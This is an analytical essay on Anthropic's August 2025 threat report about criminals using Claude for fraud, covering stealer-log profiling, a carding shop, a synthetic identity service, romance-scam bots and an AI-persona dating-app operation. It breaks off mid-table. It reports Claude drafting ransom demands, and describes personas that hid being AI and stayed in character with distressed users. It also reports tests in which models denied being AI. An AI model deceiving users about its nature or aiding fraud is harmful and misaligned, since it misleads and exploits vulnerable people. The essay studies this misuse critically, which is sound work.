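# AI across the fraud supply chain: Anthropic's August 2025 report on criminal use of Claude

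## What the report says and how a fraud is divided into stages

Online fraud is often the work of several people who have never met. One infects computers and copies their data, another buys and sorts it, and a third ends up with the victim's money. The steps from stolen data to payout make up the fraud supply chain.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) claims that criminals now use AI at every one of these steps. Anthropic is the US company that develops Claude, an AI model that writes text and computer code. It published the report on 27 August 2025 under the names of Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein. The company's Threat Intelligence team had collected ten cases in which people used Claude, or tried to, for crime or espionage. Security teams use the term "threat actor" for a person or group they track for malicious activity, and Anthropic labels some threat actors with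 GTG numbers.

Anthropic's August 2025 report covers fraud last and briefly, with one page of introduction and one page for each of four cases. The opening case, GTG-2002, takes seven pages. It describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run software on a user's computer, to break into networks and steal data, then threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. The criminal may have hit at least 17 organisations. The report then gives long accounts of North Koreans who held remote technology jobs with Claude's help, and of someone in Britain who sold ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

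In its website announcement, Anthropic summarised the extortion, North Korean worker and ransomware cases. It left the four fraud cases to the full report, but called the growth of AI-enhanced fraud and cybercrime particularly concerning. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Warns of ‘Sophisticated’ Cybercrime Via Claude LLM*, which dates the announcement to that Wednesday, uses the extortion case as its example.

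On the summary page Anthropic makes four headline claims, in these words:

1. "Agentic AI systems are being weaponized." (Agentic systems carry out tasks themselves as well as answering questions.)
2. "AI lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime."
3. "Cybercriminals are embedding AI throughout their operations."
4. **"AI is being used for all stages of fraud operations."** This is the claim about fraud.

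Anthropic gives three examples to support its claim about "all stages" of fraud: analysing stolen data, stealing credit card information and creating false identities. The card example is a loose fit, because the card shop described in the report's fraud pages checked and resold cards that somebody had already stolen. Three examples also fall short of "all stages", and Anthropic never lists the stages, which a reader would need to test the claim.

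### One fraud, step by step

Ana, an invented victim, keeps her passwords and payment card details in her browser. She installs a free program that comes with an infostealer, which is malware that copies the passwords, cookies and browsing records on a computer. Cookies are small files that, among other things, keep a person logged in to a website. The copied data is called a stealer log. Whoever infected her laptop has thousands of these logs and no particular interest in Ana, so he sells hers.

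The buyer goes through the log and learns that Ana uses a certain bank, shops at two or three places online and visits a dating site most evenings. The buyer sorts these details into a profile of who she is and which approach might work on her.

Ana's card number goes to a different criminal, who runs a carding shop. Carding means testing, selling and using stolen payment cards. Testing matters because Ana may have cancelled the card, and buyers will not come back to a shop that sells cards that don't work.

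Somebody else combines her date of birth and identity number with an invented name and address. This mix of real and invented details is called a synthetic identity. He then opens a bank account in the invented name.

Then a stranger writes to Ana on the dating site. He is attentive, and after some weeks he says he needs money for a hospital bill. This is a romance scam, in which a criminal feigns affection to get money from a victim. Ana transfers the money to the false person's account. In the last step, the payout, an accomplice moves it on as cash or cryptocurrency before the bank reacts.

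Police reporting supports the general picture of fraud as a trade divided among many criminals. *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025), an assessment by Europol, the European Union's police agency, includes a diagram that runs from theft techniques, through brokers who deal in data and access to computers, to marketplaces and finally exploitation. According to heise online's *Europol*, a news article on that assessment, some gangs only analyse stolen data and sell the analysis as a service. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) adds that fraudsters often sell stolen data on to other criminals, who hit the same victims again. It also describes small, specialised markets for card data, bank accounts and stealer malware, some of which vet their members.

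Ana's story is tidier than most real frauds, though. A card thief has no need of love letters, and a romance scammer can find victims without buying a log. The most careful outside attempt to break fraud into parts avoids a fixed order altogether. Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)*, sort the behaviour of fraudsters by goal. They worked at MITRE, a US research organisation, with banks, retailers and security companies, and they arrived at seven goals, which they call tactics:

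- reconnaissance, or gathering information for later use;
- resource development, which covers making, buying or stealing accounts, documents and tools;
- initial access, the first foothold;
- defence evasion, or avoiding detection;
- positioning, which means preparing the ground once inside, for instance by changing account settings;
- execution, where the criminal runs the malicious code or starts the fraudulent payment;
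- monetization, the conversion of stolen assets into money the criminal can use.

Most of these stages come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how hackers behave, but positioning and monetization are new. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) explains that ATT&CK didn't cover how fraudsters prepare accounts and extract value, and that a fraud succeeds only if the money moves.

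Bergeron and colleagues also state that tactics are not phases of an incident and that not every tactic appears in every incident. The phrase "all stages of fraud" is therefore ambiguous. A claim about all seven goals would be much stronger than a claim about the three tasks Anthropic names. Anthropic wrote its report eight months before the framework existed.

### Four cases, four actors

The table matches the four fraud cases to the steps of Ana's story. It refers to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting an AI model to outside data and tools.

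| Stage | What Claude did | What is known of the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Infection and theft | No fraud case | – |
| Profile | Sorted stealer logs through MCP and built profiles of victims | Showed the tool on a Russian-speaking hacking forum |
| Card testing and resale | Helped maintain and extend a shop's card-checking software, through Claude Code | Spanish-speaking; ran an invite-only carding service |
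| False identity | Helped with unspecified parts of a service's infrastructure | Launched a working service; nothing else specific to the case |
| Scam message | Wrote emotionally fluent replies for a bot on the messaging app Telegram | Unnamed; the bot's messages and linked channels were mainly in Chinese |
| Payout | No fraud case | – |

Two rows are empty. The gap at the start is consistent with Anthropic's argument, which describes a chain that begins with the analysis of stolen data. But Anthropic also says the chain extends to monetization, and the evidence for that is thin. The closest match is the carding shop. Its operator makes money by selling cards, but the buyer still has to turn a card into goods or cash, and the work Anthropic attributes to Claude was on checking the cards. None of the four cases involves Claude helping to move a victim's money or hide where it went.

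No single case in the fraud pages covers every stage. The four cases, none of which has a GTG number, concern separate actors, apparently working in different languages, and Anthropic reports no dealings between them. The "end-to-end fraud supply chain" in the introduction is therefore a composite of the four.

Building a composite from separate cases is defensible. If fraud is a trade among specialists, as Europol's assessments suggest, an investigator should not expect to find one person at every step, and an AI-assisted supply chain would look roughly like a set of specialists who each use AI. But the composite cannot show that AI was used throughout any single fraud, from stolen data to payout, or that the output of one of these tools was ever used in another.

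In the report's lead case, GTG-2002, Anthropic follows one operator from the search for targets to the ransom note and states what Claude did in each of five phases. That is a full chain, though the crime is extortion. The fraud pages contain no comparable account. Only one entry in their closing list of implications concerns a stage, analysing data and choosing victims. Three others concern how quickly criminals can build software, how well it survives blocking and how advanced it is.

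The distinction is easily lost in secondhand accounts. Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, a summary for corporate security chiefs, puts the fraud cases under a heading about AI powering "end-to-end fraud ecosystems" and lists the tasks one after another, as if they were all part of a single system.

### What a model provider can see

As a model provider, Anthropic can examine prompts (the text that a user or a user's software sends to the model), the model's outputs, and the accounts behind them, and its evidence reflects that access. On a page about other misuse cases, Anthropic describes using Clio, an automated analysis tool designed to preserve privacy, to search large volumes of conversations for patterns. It also uses classifiers, which automatically check what users ask for and what Claude answers.

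An AI provider does not usually see a fraud's victims, the losses, the bank transfers, or what the same criminal does with another company's model. The report's pages on fraud therefore give no count of victims and no sum of money. The one large number in them, more than 10,000 monthly users for the romance-scam bot, is a count of people using the bot, not victims.

Some of what Anthropic knows came from outside its logs. It found the Telegram bot through a lead from an independent researcher, and the log analyst had shown off his tool on a forum. Anthropic relied on the FBI for information about the North Korean job scheme's income.

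A bank has nearly the opposite view. Bergeron and colleagues include a technique in their framework only if the institution can see its effects during the incident. Ana's bank could see her transfer and, with luck, the false account, but it could not know whether a person or a model wrote the messages that persuaded her. Joining the two views would require matching a provider's accounts to a bank's cases, and Anthropic reports no such matches for the four frauds. Cunningham and colleagues put worldwide losses to scams and bank fraud at $580 billion in 2025, but this total does not separate fraud with AI from fraud without it.

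Sometimes even the conversations reveal little about a fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, filled them with personas powered by Claude, and advertised the personas as real people. The studio's standing instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged. Models from other providers suggested replies for hired workers and made the profile pictures. Anthropic could piece the operation together only by looking well beyond single conversations.

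Many of the prompts and documents reproduced in the extortion and North Korean cases are labelled "simulated", and Anthropic's announcement says its own team created such examples for research and demonstration. They illustrate what investigators found but are not transcripts of it. heise online's *Threat report* rightly stressed that the cases themselves were real events, not laboratory tests. The two images in the fraud pages have no such label. Anthropic presents one as the log analyst's own demonstration and the other as a redacted request to the romance-scam bot.

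Anthropic also extends its findings to models it does not run. It writes that the cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models available, but gives no data from other developers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) repeats the sentence almost word for word and acknowledges that the company can see only how people use Claude.

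The guess is reasonable, since a criminal has little reason to be loyal to one brand of model. Only the other developers could show how often it holds and for which kinds of fraud, and heise online wondered whether they would be as open as Anthropic. The only direct evidence of other models in the report's pages on fraud is the Telegram bot, which offered its users several models and advertised Claude as the one with high "EQ", or emotional intelligence.

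## Stolen data, stolen cards and false identities

### Turning a stealer log into a profile

The simplest way for a criminal to use a stealer log is to search it for a bank or email login, try it, and move on to the next log if it fails. The log's browsing records mostly go unused.

The actor in Anthropic's stealer-log case wanted to use those records too. This person, who was active on the Russian-speaking forum XSS, connected Claude to stolen logs through MCP, so that the model could work on the files directly. The resulting tool did four things:

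- It sorted the websites a victim had visited into categories, with labels such as "SOCIALINK", "DARK" and "GAME".
- It tracked how often the victim visited each site and ranked the victim's interests.
- It looked for security weaknesses in the way the victim used the browser.
- It combined the results into a profile of the victim's behaviour.

In Ana's case, a password search would turn up her bank login. A profile would add that she visits a dating site most evenings, which a romance scammer would find more useful than a password. The profile would also stay useful after she changed her password, because she would probably keep the same habits. A criminal with thousands of logs could also compare profiles to decide whom to approach first, which Anthropic calls "victim prioritization".

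It is less clear how much of this needed Claude. A short program can count visits to websites. A language model probably helps more with sorting the sites, since it can often work out what an unfamiliar one is for. Anthropic doesn't separate Claude's contribution from that of ordinary code, and it gives no figures for how many logs the tool processed or how accurate the profiles were. If Ana shared her laptop with a teenage son, the tool might well have attributed his interest in gaming to her.

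The actor's forum demonstration is decent evidence that the tool existed and could produce a profile, but it doesn't establish that anyone used a profile to commit fraud. Anthropic writes that the tool allowed "more sophisticated targeting for subsequent attacks" but describes no such attack. Malware had already copied the profiled people's data into the logs that the tool analysed, so they were potential victims only of a further crime. Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale*, an article for corporate security staff, instead presents them as potential targets of malware or hacking.

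One sentence in the stealer-log case is weak evidence of what the actor did, because it seems to have been copied from another case by mistake. Anthropic writes that the actor was "iterating on code with Claude's assistance to refine evasion techniques and operational reliability". The same sentence appears two pages earlier, in the case of a Russian-speaking developer who used Claude to write malware. It fits that case, because much of the developer's work went into hiding malware from security software. Nothing else in the stealer-log case concerns evasion, and someone who sorts stolen browsing records has little to evade. The two actors could be the same person, but Anthropic doesn't link them.

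### Why a card shop needs reliable checking

Buyers and sellers of stolen cards want to know how many in a batch still work, and some businesses specialize in checking them. One large card-checking service, Try2Check, started in 2005. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cybercriminal Network Fueling the Global Stolen Credit Card Trade is Dismantled* (2023) announced charges against its alleged operator, a Russian man, and the seizure of its websites. According to the department, criminals ran large batches of stolen cards through the service to show prospective buyers what percentage remained active. Try2Check performed at least 17 million checks in the 13 months from September 2021, and prosecutors say the operator made at least $18 million in bitcoin.

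Checking also settles disputes between criminals. A buyer can't take a seller to court, so a checker that both sides trust is worth paying for. Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site, reported that Try2Check charged 20 cents per check and became the official checker for several of the largest card shops. Customers who paid for the check when they bought a card got an automatic refund if the card was dead.

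The Spanish-speaking actor in Anthropic's carding case used Claude Code to write software that let the invite-only shop rotate among three card-checking services and continue automatically if one failed. Claude also helped the shop process cards in batches and make its checks less conspicuous.

Claude helped make an existing criminal business more dependable, much as a developer might improve the payment system of an honest online shop. None of this work involved stealing cards, but it could still do harm, since a shop that rarely breaks down can pass more working cards to people who will misuse them. Anthropic's phrase "maintain and enhance" implies that the shop was already running, and Anthropic's account of the case doesn't include how anyone stole the cards. Some readers overstated Claude's role. Security Management, for example, wrote that the actor used Claude Code to build a website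 designed to steal card information.

Card checking didn't depend on AI, either. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* for 2025 from Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, attributes that year's growth in card testing to "industrial-scale support ecosystems". The actor's shop relied on outside checking services of this kind, and Claude helped write the software that connected it to them.

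Anthropic gives no figures for the shop's customers, cards or income, so it could have been a large market or a private arrangement among a few dozen people. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported US Justice Department figures for one large card market, BidenCash: more than 117,000 customers, over 15 million card numbers and sets of personal details, and at least $17 million in revenue since March 2022. American authorities had taken over BidenCash's web addresses and seized some of its cryptocurrency.

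### The page with the wrong text

In the only informative sentence of the synthetic identity case, Anthropic reports that an actor "successfully launched an operational synthetic identity service" and used Claude for various components of the infrastructure. In the PDF stored on 28 August 2025, the day after publication, the rest of the text on the actor and the techniques repeats the carding case word for word, including the five techniques and the statement that the actor "operated a carding service". The impact assessment is also the same.

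The duplicated text is about checking cards, so it belongs to the carding case. Its duplication is most likely a layout mistake. The table of contents also gives a page number that is one too high for each of the four fraud cases, which suggests the layout was changed late. One person could in principle have run both services, but Anthropic presents them as separate cases and never suggests a connection.

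The report does not make clear what the identity service sold, which might have been invented names with real identity numbers, forged documents, or ready-to-use bank accounts. It also does not specify where the real personal details came from, which components Claude worked on, or whether a bank ever accepted one of the false people as a customer. This is a serious gap, because false identities are one of Anthropic's three headline examples of AI in fraud. The report describes at some length how North Korean workers used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, but they wanted to deceive employers rather than lenders.

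Anthropic does not appear to have corrected the page. An archived copy of the web announcement (Anthropic, 2025) from 23 November 2026 has no correction note, and an earlier copy, from 20 March 2026, still links to the PDF at its original address. This isn't conclusive, because a company can replace a file without changing its address or telling anyone, but no corrected version is known.

Some press coverage repeated the mistake. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that the synthetic identity service "rotates between three card validation services". That is a fair reading of the page as printed, but it almost certainly describes the wrong business.

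Forrester also went further than its source by listing the creation of synthetic identities for financial fraud among criminals' uses of Claude. Anthropic mentions only help with the service's infrastructure, so Claude might have written the website without producing any identities. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns* names synthetic identity operations as one kind of AI-powered fraud, but gives details only for the other three fraud cases. None of the three outlets mentions the duplicated text.

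### What the extortion case includes

GTG-2002, the extortion case, also involved stolen data, and Anthropic describes what Claude did with it in much more detail. The criminal copied files from organisations that included healthcare providers, a financial institution and a defence contractor. Claude extracted thousands of individual records from these files, including addresses, financial information and medical histories.

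Claude then analysed the organisations' finances to work out how much to demand from each. Each ransom note included the victim's financial figures and number of employees, along with threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. Anthropic writes that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but elsewhere in the same case it writes that they occasionally exceeded $500,000, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

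Claude also wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which set out several ways to make money from one theft. The criminal could blackmail the organisation, sell its data to other criminals, or blackmail the individuals whose records were in the files. Selling the data would bring this case closest to the fraud supply chain, because sellers of false identities need names, addresses and bank details. Anthropic doesn't report any such sale.

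The count of at least 17 organisations indicates the operation's reach, but not the losses. The dollar amounts are what the criminal demanded, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

Anthropic says it banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity, added another detection method and shared technical details with partners. According to its announcement, it also shared such details with the relevant authorities.

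Anthropic doesn't describe any steps it took against the misuse in the stealer-log, carding and synthetic identity cases, although it promises to do so on the opening page of its report. It also gives no victim counts or losses for these cases. Security Management wrote that Anthropic took steps to cut off access in each of the ten cases once it discovered them. That is probably true, because the company usually responds by banning accounts, but Anthropic doesn't confirm it in its account of the fraud cases. In its announcement, Anthropic says the abuses led to better safeguards, but it is referring only to the extortion, North Korean and ransomware cases.

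The missing figures are partly excused by the limits on what Anthropic can see. The extortionist had Claude study each victim and write the demand, so Anthropic could see the scale of the crime in its own records. But finished card-checking software runs on the criminal's server, where Anthropic cannot watch it. The excuse is weaker for the stealer logs, because the tool passed victims' data to Claude, and Anthropic could presumably have estimated how many people the actor profiled. Nor do these limits explain why Anthropic left out its own response.

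### A card shop with a known operator

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a cluster of criminals that the company tracks as GTG-50014. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large databases and threatening to publish them. One member of the cluster, a French speaker who used the alias "frkoo", was linked to several breaches and also ran a card shop.

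Each record for sale included information about the card's issuer and the cardholder's full personal details. Buyers could see the victims' addresses on an interactive map. They reached the shop through an app inside Telegram or a website whose address imitated that of the French national police. Anthropic believes the police name was branding, not a trick to catch victims. The platform behind the shop also held a searchable collection of data from French breaches, including about 400,000 records with bank account numbers from a telecoms or internet provider.

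The operator frkoo was tied to breaches, collected other people's stolen data and sold card records. This is better evidence of AI use across several steps of one criminal business than any of the 2025 fraud cases, which involved separate actors. It doesn't show a complete chain, because Anthropic doesn't say that the cards in the shop came from frkoo's own breaches. Other members of the cluster took millions of payment card records from a technology provider, but they used the data to demand a ransom, and Anthropic doesn't connect those records to the shop.

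In the 2026 case, members of the cluster also got access to AI by stealing AI keys from organisations they broke into. These keys work like passwords that let software use a model at the owner's expense. The criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations, and frkoo continued to develop the card shop during this time. The requests appeared to come from the key's owner, so banning the criminals' own accounts does not stop this kind of use. The provider also has to find the stolen key and get its owner to replace it.

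This time Anthropic describes its response, which was to ban the accounts it had linked to the cluster, add measures to detect the same actors, and contact government authorities, industry partners and victims. It still doesn't say how many cards the shop sold or how much revenue it made, and it says little about which parts of the software Claude wrote. Anthropic does estimate how many people were reached by the dating-app network in the same report, presumably because the network's conversations ran through Claude, whereas the card shop's sales did not.

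## AI-written messages in romance scams

A romance scam takes a lot of writing. The scammer has to send attentive messages every day for weeks to several victims at once, possibly in a language he doesn't speak. One of the four fraud cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report is about a tool that helped with this work.

### A bot that drafts messages

Scammers sent requests to a Telegram bot, which replied with text or pictures. Anthropic reports that the scams targeted people in the United States, Japan and Korea. The bot's operators recommended Claude, which they called a "high EQ model", for emotional replies, while other models made images for the scammers' profiles. The scammers still ran the scams themselves, deciding what to ask for and whether to send the result.

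The lead came from Frank McKenna, who runs a website about fraud. Anthropic links to his post, FrankonFraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT*, which introduces a slide presentation from June 2025. The bot's Telegram channel displayed users' requests, so McKenna could see what scammers were asking for. The slides, FrankonFraud's *SUPER-AI Scammers ChatGPT*, show users asking for compliments, face swaps on photographs and a picture to prove that the sender had been in hospital. One user asked for an English translation of a Chinese message to a man called Peter. In it, the sender told him to rest more for his blood pressure and looked forward to going to the supermarket with him.

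McKenna gives a sadder example in FrankonFraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes*. An elderly man had told a scammer that his daughter wanted him to move to California so she could help him, but that he didn't want to get in her way. The scammer gave this to the bot, which wrote a reply about the man's "deep fatherly love".

McKenna counted more than 81,000 channel members in the presentation and more than 131,000 in the post about the elderly man. He doesn't explain the difference, but the channel may have grown, or he may have counted two different channels. Both numbers are far above the 10,000 or more monthly users that Anthropic reports, partly because membership includes everyone who has joined and not left, even those who looked only once. Anthropic's figure is the better guide to activity because it counts people who used the bot within a month. Neither measure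 gives the number of victims, since one user might be targeting thirty people and another might be a fraud investigator like McKenna.

McKenna and Anthropic also differ on whether the bot ran on Claude. In the slides, McKenna wrote that the bot "claims to use" Claude and ChatGPT, although his introductory post doesn't include that caution. Anthropic states as a fact that the bot uses Claude. Anthropic could have checked its own records, but it doesn't say that it found the bot's requests there or that it banned the operators' accounts. The operators had an obvious reason to advertise famous models whether or not they used them. Anthropic's statement is better evidence than the advertisement, but it doesn't establish how many of the messages Claude wrote.

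### How scam compounds use AI

Many romance scammers work for large criminal organisations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, examines romance baiting, in which a criminal wins a victim's trust and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors whom gangs had held in compounds and forced to work.

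Junior staff send large numbers of opening messages, often pretending to have the wrong number. They then chat for weeks or months with the people who answer and seem to have money. Once a victim trusts them, the junior staff hand the conversation to senior staff, who take the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the chatting and the rest handled money, management and technology. In their summary, Gressel and colleagues apply the 87% figure to scam labour in general, but one division can't establish that. The handover is better supported, since 127 of the 145 insiders described it.

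The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish their drafts, translate, and suggest replies to messages they pasted in from victims. The Telegram bot had much the same uses. The researchers found the 34 through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the result doesn't prove that every compound uses AI, but the practice probably isn't rare.

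None of the insiders described a scam in which AI handled the trust-building stage alone. They gave cost as the main reason, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI model. Greenberg (2026), in the WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, adds that some compounds collect ransoms for releasing their workers. A gang that automates its chats would lose that income.

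Some companies sell software that adds AI tools to scammers' chats. Di Girolamo (2026), in *Deceptive by Design*, a report for the US nonprofit C4ADS, examined two sets of these tools after interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One, KT Smart Translation, works with 14 social media platforms and covers more than 100 languages, with ChatGPT as one of its four translation services. It also includes a Google Gemini chatbot and a role-play chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users can give the role-play chatbot facts about a profession, and it suggests what a person in that job might say. Bosses can read along in Chinese translation.

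The other set, sold as 007TG, included a program that used OpenAI's models to draft automatic replies and helped workers pass targets to one another. A different 007TG product, CloudSeven, lets employers monitor their workers' screens. Its code can connect to models from more than 20 families and suppliers, including Claude.

Di Girolamo's summary lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as models that companies have built into scam software. The list is accurate, but it isn't evidence that Claude wrote to victims through these tools. The code shows which models CloudSeven could call, but Di Girolamo couldn't determine which ones, if any, its monitoring component used. Encryption also hid part of the 007TG reply program's code. The company behind 007TG blamed hackers when it closed in December 2025, and the closure limited further investigation.

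OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and produce social media posts, and OpenAI concludes that they were adding AI to existing scam methods. The examples are more often investment scams than romance scams, but the writing tasks overlap. One Cambodian operation had ChatGPT invent biographies for fake investment experts, then pasted in messages from targets and asked it to continue the conversation in character. A centre in Myanmar also used it for office work, such as assigning desks and dormitory places.

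OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI criminal scam operation* describes another case, in which a network did use fake dating profiles, alongside fictitious investment experts and police officers. The network used ChatGPT to translate and generate its conversations with targets.

OpenAI also reports that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and estimates that this is up to three times as often as people use it for scams. If Ana had pasted the stranger's request for hospital money into ChatGPT, she might well have received a warning. But the ratio is a weak measure of how much ChatGPT helps compared with how much it harms. OpenAI doesn't explain how it made the estimate, and it can't count scammers it hasn't recognised. A single successful scam can also cost someone their savings, while many of the checks are probably of texts the person would have ignored anyway.

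Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that AI came into wide use in romance scams only recently. Graphika, a company that investigates deceptive online networks, found little generative AI in the romance scams it reported on in 2025. Its *Fauxmantic Overtures* describes increasing use of AI-written text and AI-made images since then, often to create detailed fake personas. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, a news report from Utah, says that romance scam losses rose 38% the previous year, but that figure covers scams with and without AI.

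### A week of texting with Claude

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the trust-building alone. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, the volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day texting with each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, wrote the agent's messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the chats and filled in during outages.

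Both partners followed a week-long agenda based on scammers' playbooks, although the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which simulated a scammer's request to install a fake investment platform.

Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew. The remaining 22 rated their trust in each partner from 1 to 5. Greenberg reports averages of 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. If people trusted both equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about seven of every thousand such experiments (p = 0.007). The AI's advantage was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). For reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, the difference could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

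The AI also got more people to do what it asked: 46% of the 22 participants complied, against 18% for the human, or about ten people against four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value, and whether it is significant depends on how many people complied with both partners. A standard test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, but about 0.18, which would not be significant, if none of them did.

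The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked the volunteer to try a productivity app that, in Greenberg's account, it described as its own work. Many people would test a friend's program as a favour but have no interest in a game. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made the volunteers suspicious. That is a fair concern, but they could have swapped the two apps for half of the volunteers. Because they didn't, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the partner and how much from the app.

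According to the paper, the human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs, though Greenberg describes the human texter as an expert in romance scams. A worker in a scam compound has months of practice and may face violence for missing a quota. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better than the study's human partners, so the experiment does not establish the headline claim that AI beats human scammers.

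The result on trust is still impressive. Participants sent most of their messages to the AI, and several described it as a good listener. One called its company "almost addictive". Part of the AI's advantage may have been that it could reply attentively all day, which would help a real scammer just as much.

According to Greenberg, only one participant realized without help that a partner was an AI. When the researchers revealed that one of each participant's two partners had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with the 11 or so expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. If they are right, participants had noticed odd moments and explained them away, and a warning beforehand might have helped. Ana would have a harder task than the participants because she would have no second partner for comparison.

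The paper lists further limits. The volunteers were mostly well educated and probably knew more about technology than many victims, which may have made them harder to fool. But the study required them to keep chatting, while a real target can stop replying. A week is also short for a scam that can last months, and installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than sending someone money. The 46% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would lose money to an AI scammer.

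### Dating apps with AI personas

By April 2026, a China-based dating-app studio that Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001 was running conversations of this kind without a person writing each reply. In two weeks that month, more than 4,700 Claude personas on its apps talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. That averages at most about 94 messages per person, though some people surely chatted far more than others.

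An American user of one of these apps swiped through profiles as on any dating app. About three in four profiles were AI personas, and the rest belonged to real people hired by the studio. Messages and matches used up an allowance, after which the user had to buy coins to continue. The personas moved each conversation through a fixed series of stages and deflected requests for photos or video calls. The hired workers took live video calls and followed users on social media, which made the app seem genuine. The studio paid them for each message, call and follow. When they texted, they tapped one of three replies suggested by a model.

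The figure of 25,000 people covers everyone who chatted, whether or not they paid, as 林 (2026) points out in the Taiwanese news article *AI交友App詐騙*. Anthropic doesn't report how many bought coins or what the studio earned.

Anthropic calls the Telegram bot a "cousin" of this operation, but the bot is harder to scale. Scammers who use it still have to read each message, ask for a reply and send it, so the number of victims depends on how many hours they can work. The studio needed people only for tasks Claude couldn't do, so it could add thousands of conversations by paying for more use of the model.

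The studio also had an easier way to get paid. The dating apps charged for the conversation itself, a little at a time, so a persona only had to keep the user interested. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam gangs leave the final request for money to their most skilled staff, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. The GTG-15001 case shows that a business can automate affectionate chat on a large scale, but not that AI can talk someone into a ruinous investment. It fits the definition of a romance scam only loosely, since the studio faked affection to sell messages.

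### Why the conversations looked harmless

The studio's role-play instructions and Claude's replies could both have appeared in an honest companion app, whose customers know they are talking to an AI. Claude did not see the advertisements that promised real people or the screen where users bought coins.

Automatic filters have the same difficulty. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 romance-baiting conversations, all from the stages before anyone asks for money, and ran them through three filters that developers use to catch harmful text. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance conversations, but for the wrong reasons. In one case, it treated an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

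However, part of the deception was visible in the studio's instructions, which told the personas never to disclose that they were automated. An honest companion app may also want its character to stay in role, so the instruction doesn't prove fraud. But these apps would have been much harder to run if the model had always told the truth to users who sincerely asked whether it was an AI. Anthropic also found a small number of exchanges in which the model's reasoning identified the harm, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude stayed in character even then, so missing context can't fully explain why it complied.

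Newer models are only somewhat better at admitting that they are AI. Greenberg reports tests from July 2026 in which the researchers told several models to pose as humans and then questioned them. Claude Opus 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 admitted to being AI when the questioner called the deception unethical and demanded the truth. When the researchers only asked whether the model was an AI or a bot, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept claiming to be human under both kinds of questioning.

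Anthropic told Greenberg that the week-long experiment had used an old model and that the company had since added new ways to detect fraud. It now tests each model on simulated romance scams before release, and Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of cases. The researchers replied that these simulations probably include the request for money. If so, the 97% is weak evidence of how the model handles the weeks of friendly conversation that come first, which gangs would most want to automate.

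## Does AI let less skilled people commit fraud?

Each criminal in Ana's story needed some skill. The buyer of her stealer log had to sort thousands of browsing records, and the stranger on the dating site had to write to her convincingly for weeks. The skill barrier is the knowledge or ability a person needs to commit a given crime. Anthropic claims on its summary page that AI has lowered this barrier, saying that people with "few technical skills" have carried out operations that used to take years of training.

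Its example is ransomware, not fraud. The claim also covers three different effects:

- **Technical skill.** AI writes working software for someone who can't program.
- **Language skill.** AI writes fluent, suitable messages for someone who doesn't know the victim's language or culture well.
- **Productivity.** AI lets someone who already has the skills work faster or take on more.

Higher productivity may lead to more crime, but it doesn't lower the skill barrier, because the same people could already commit the crime. Anthropic's cases support different effects:

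| Case | Anthropic's account of the person's ability | Effect it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stealer-log profiling | Advanced at processing data | Productivity |
| Carding shop | Technically sophisticated | Productivity |
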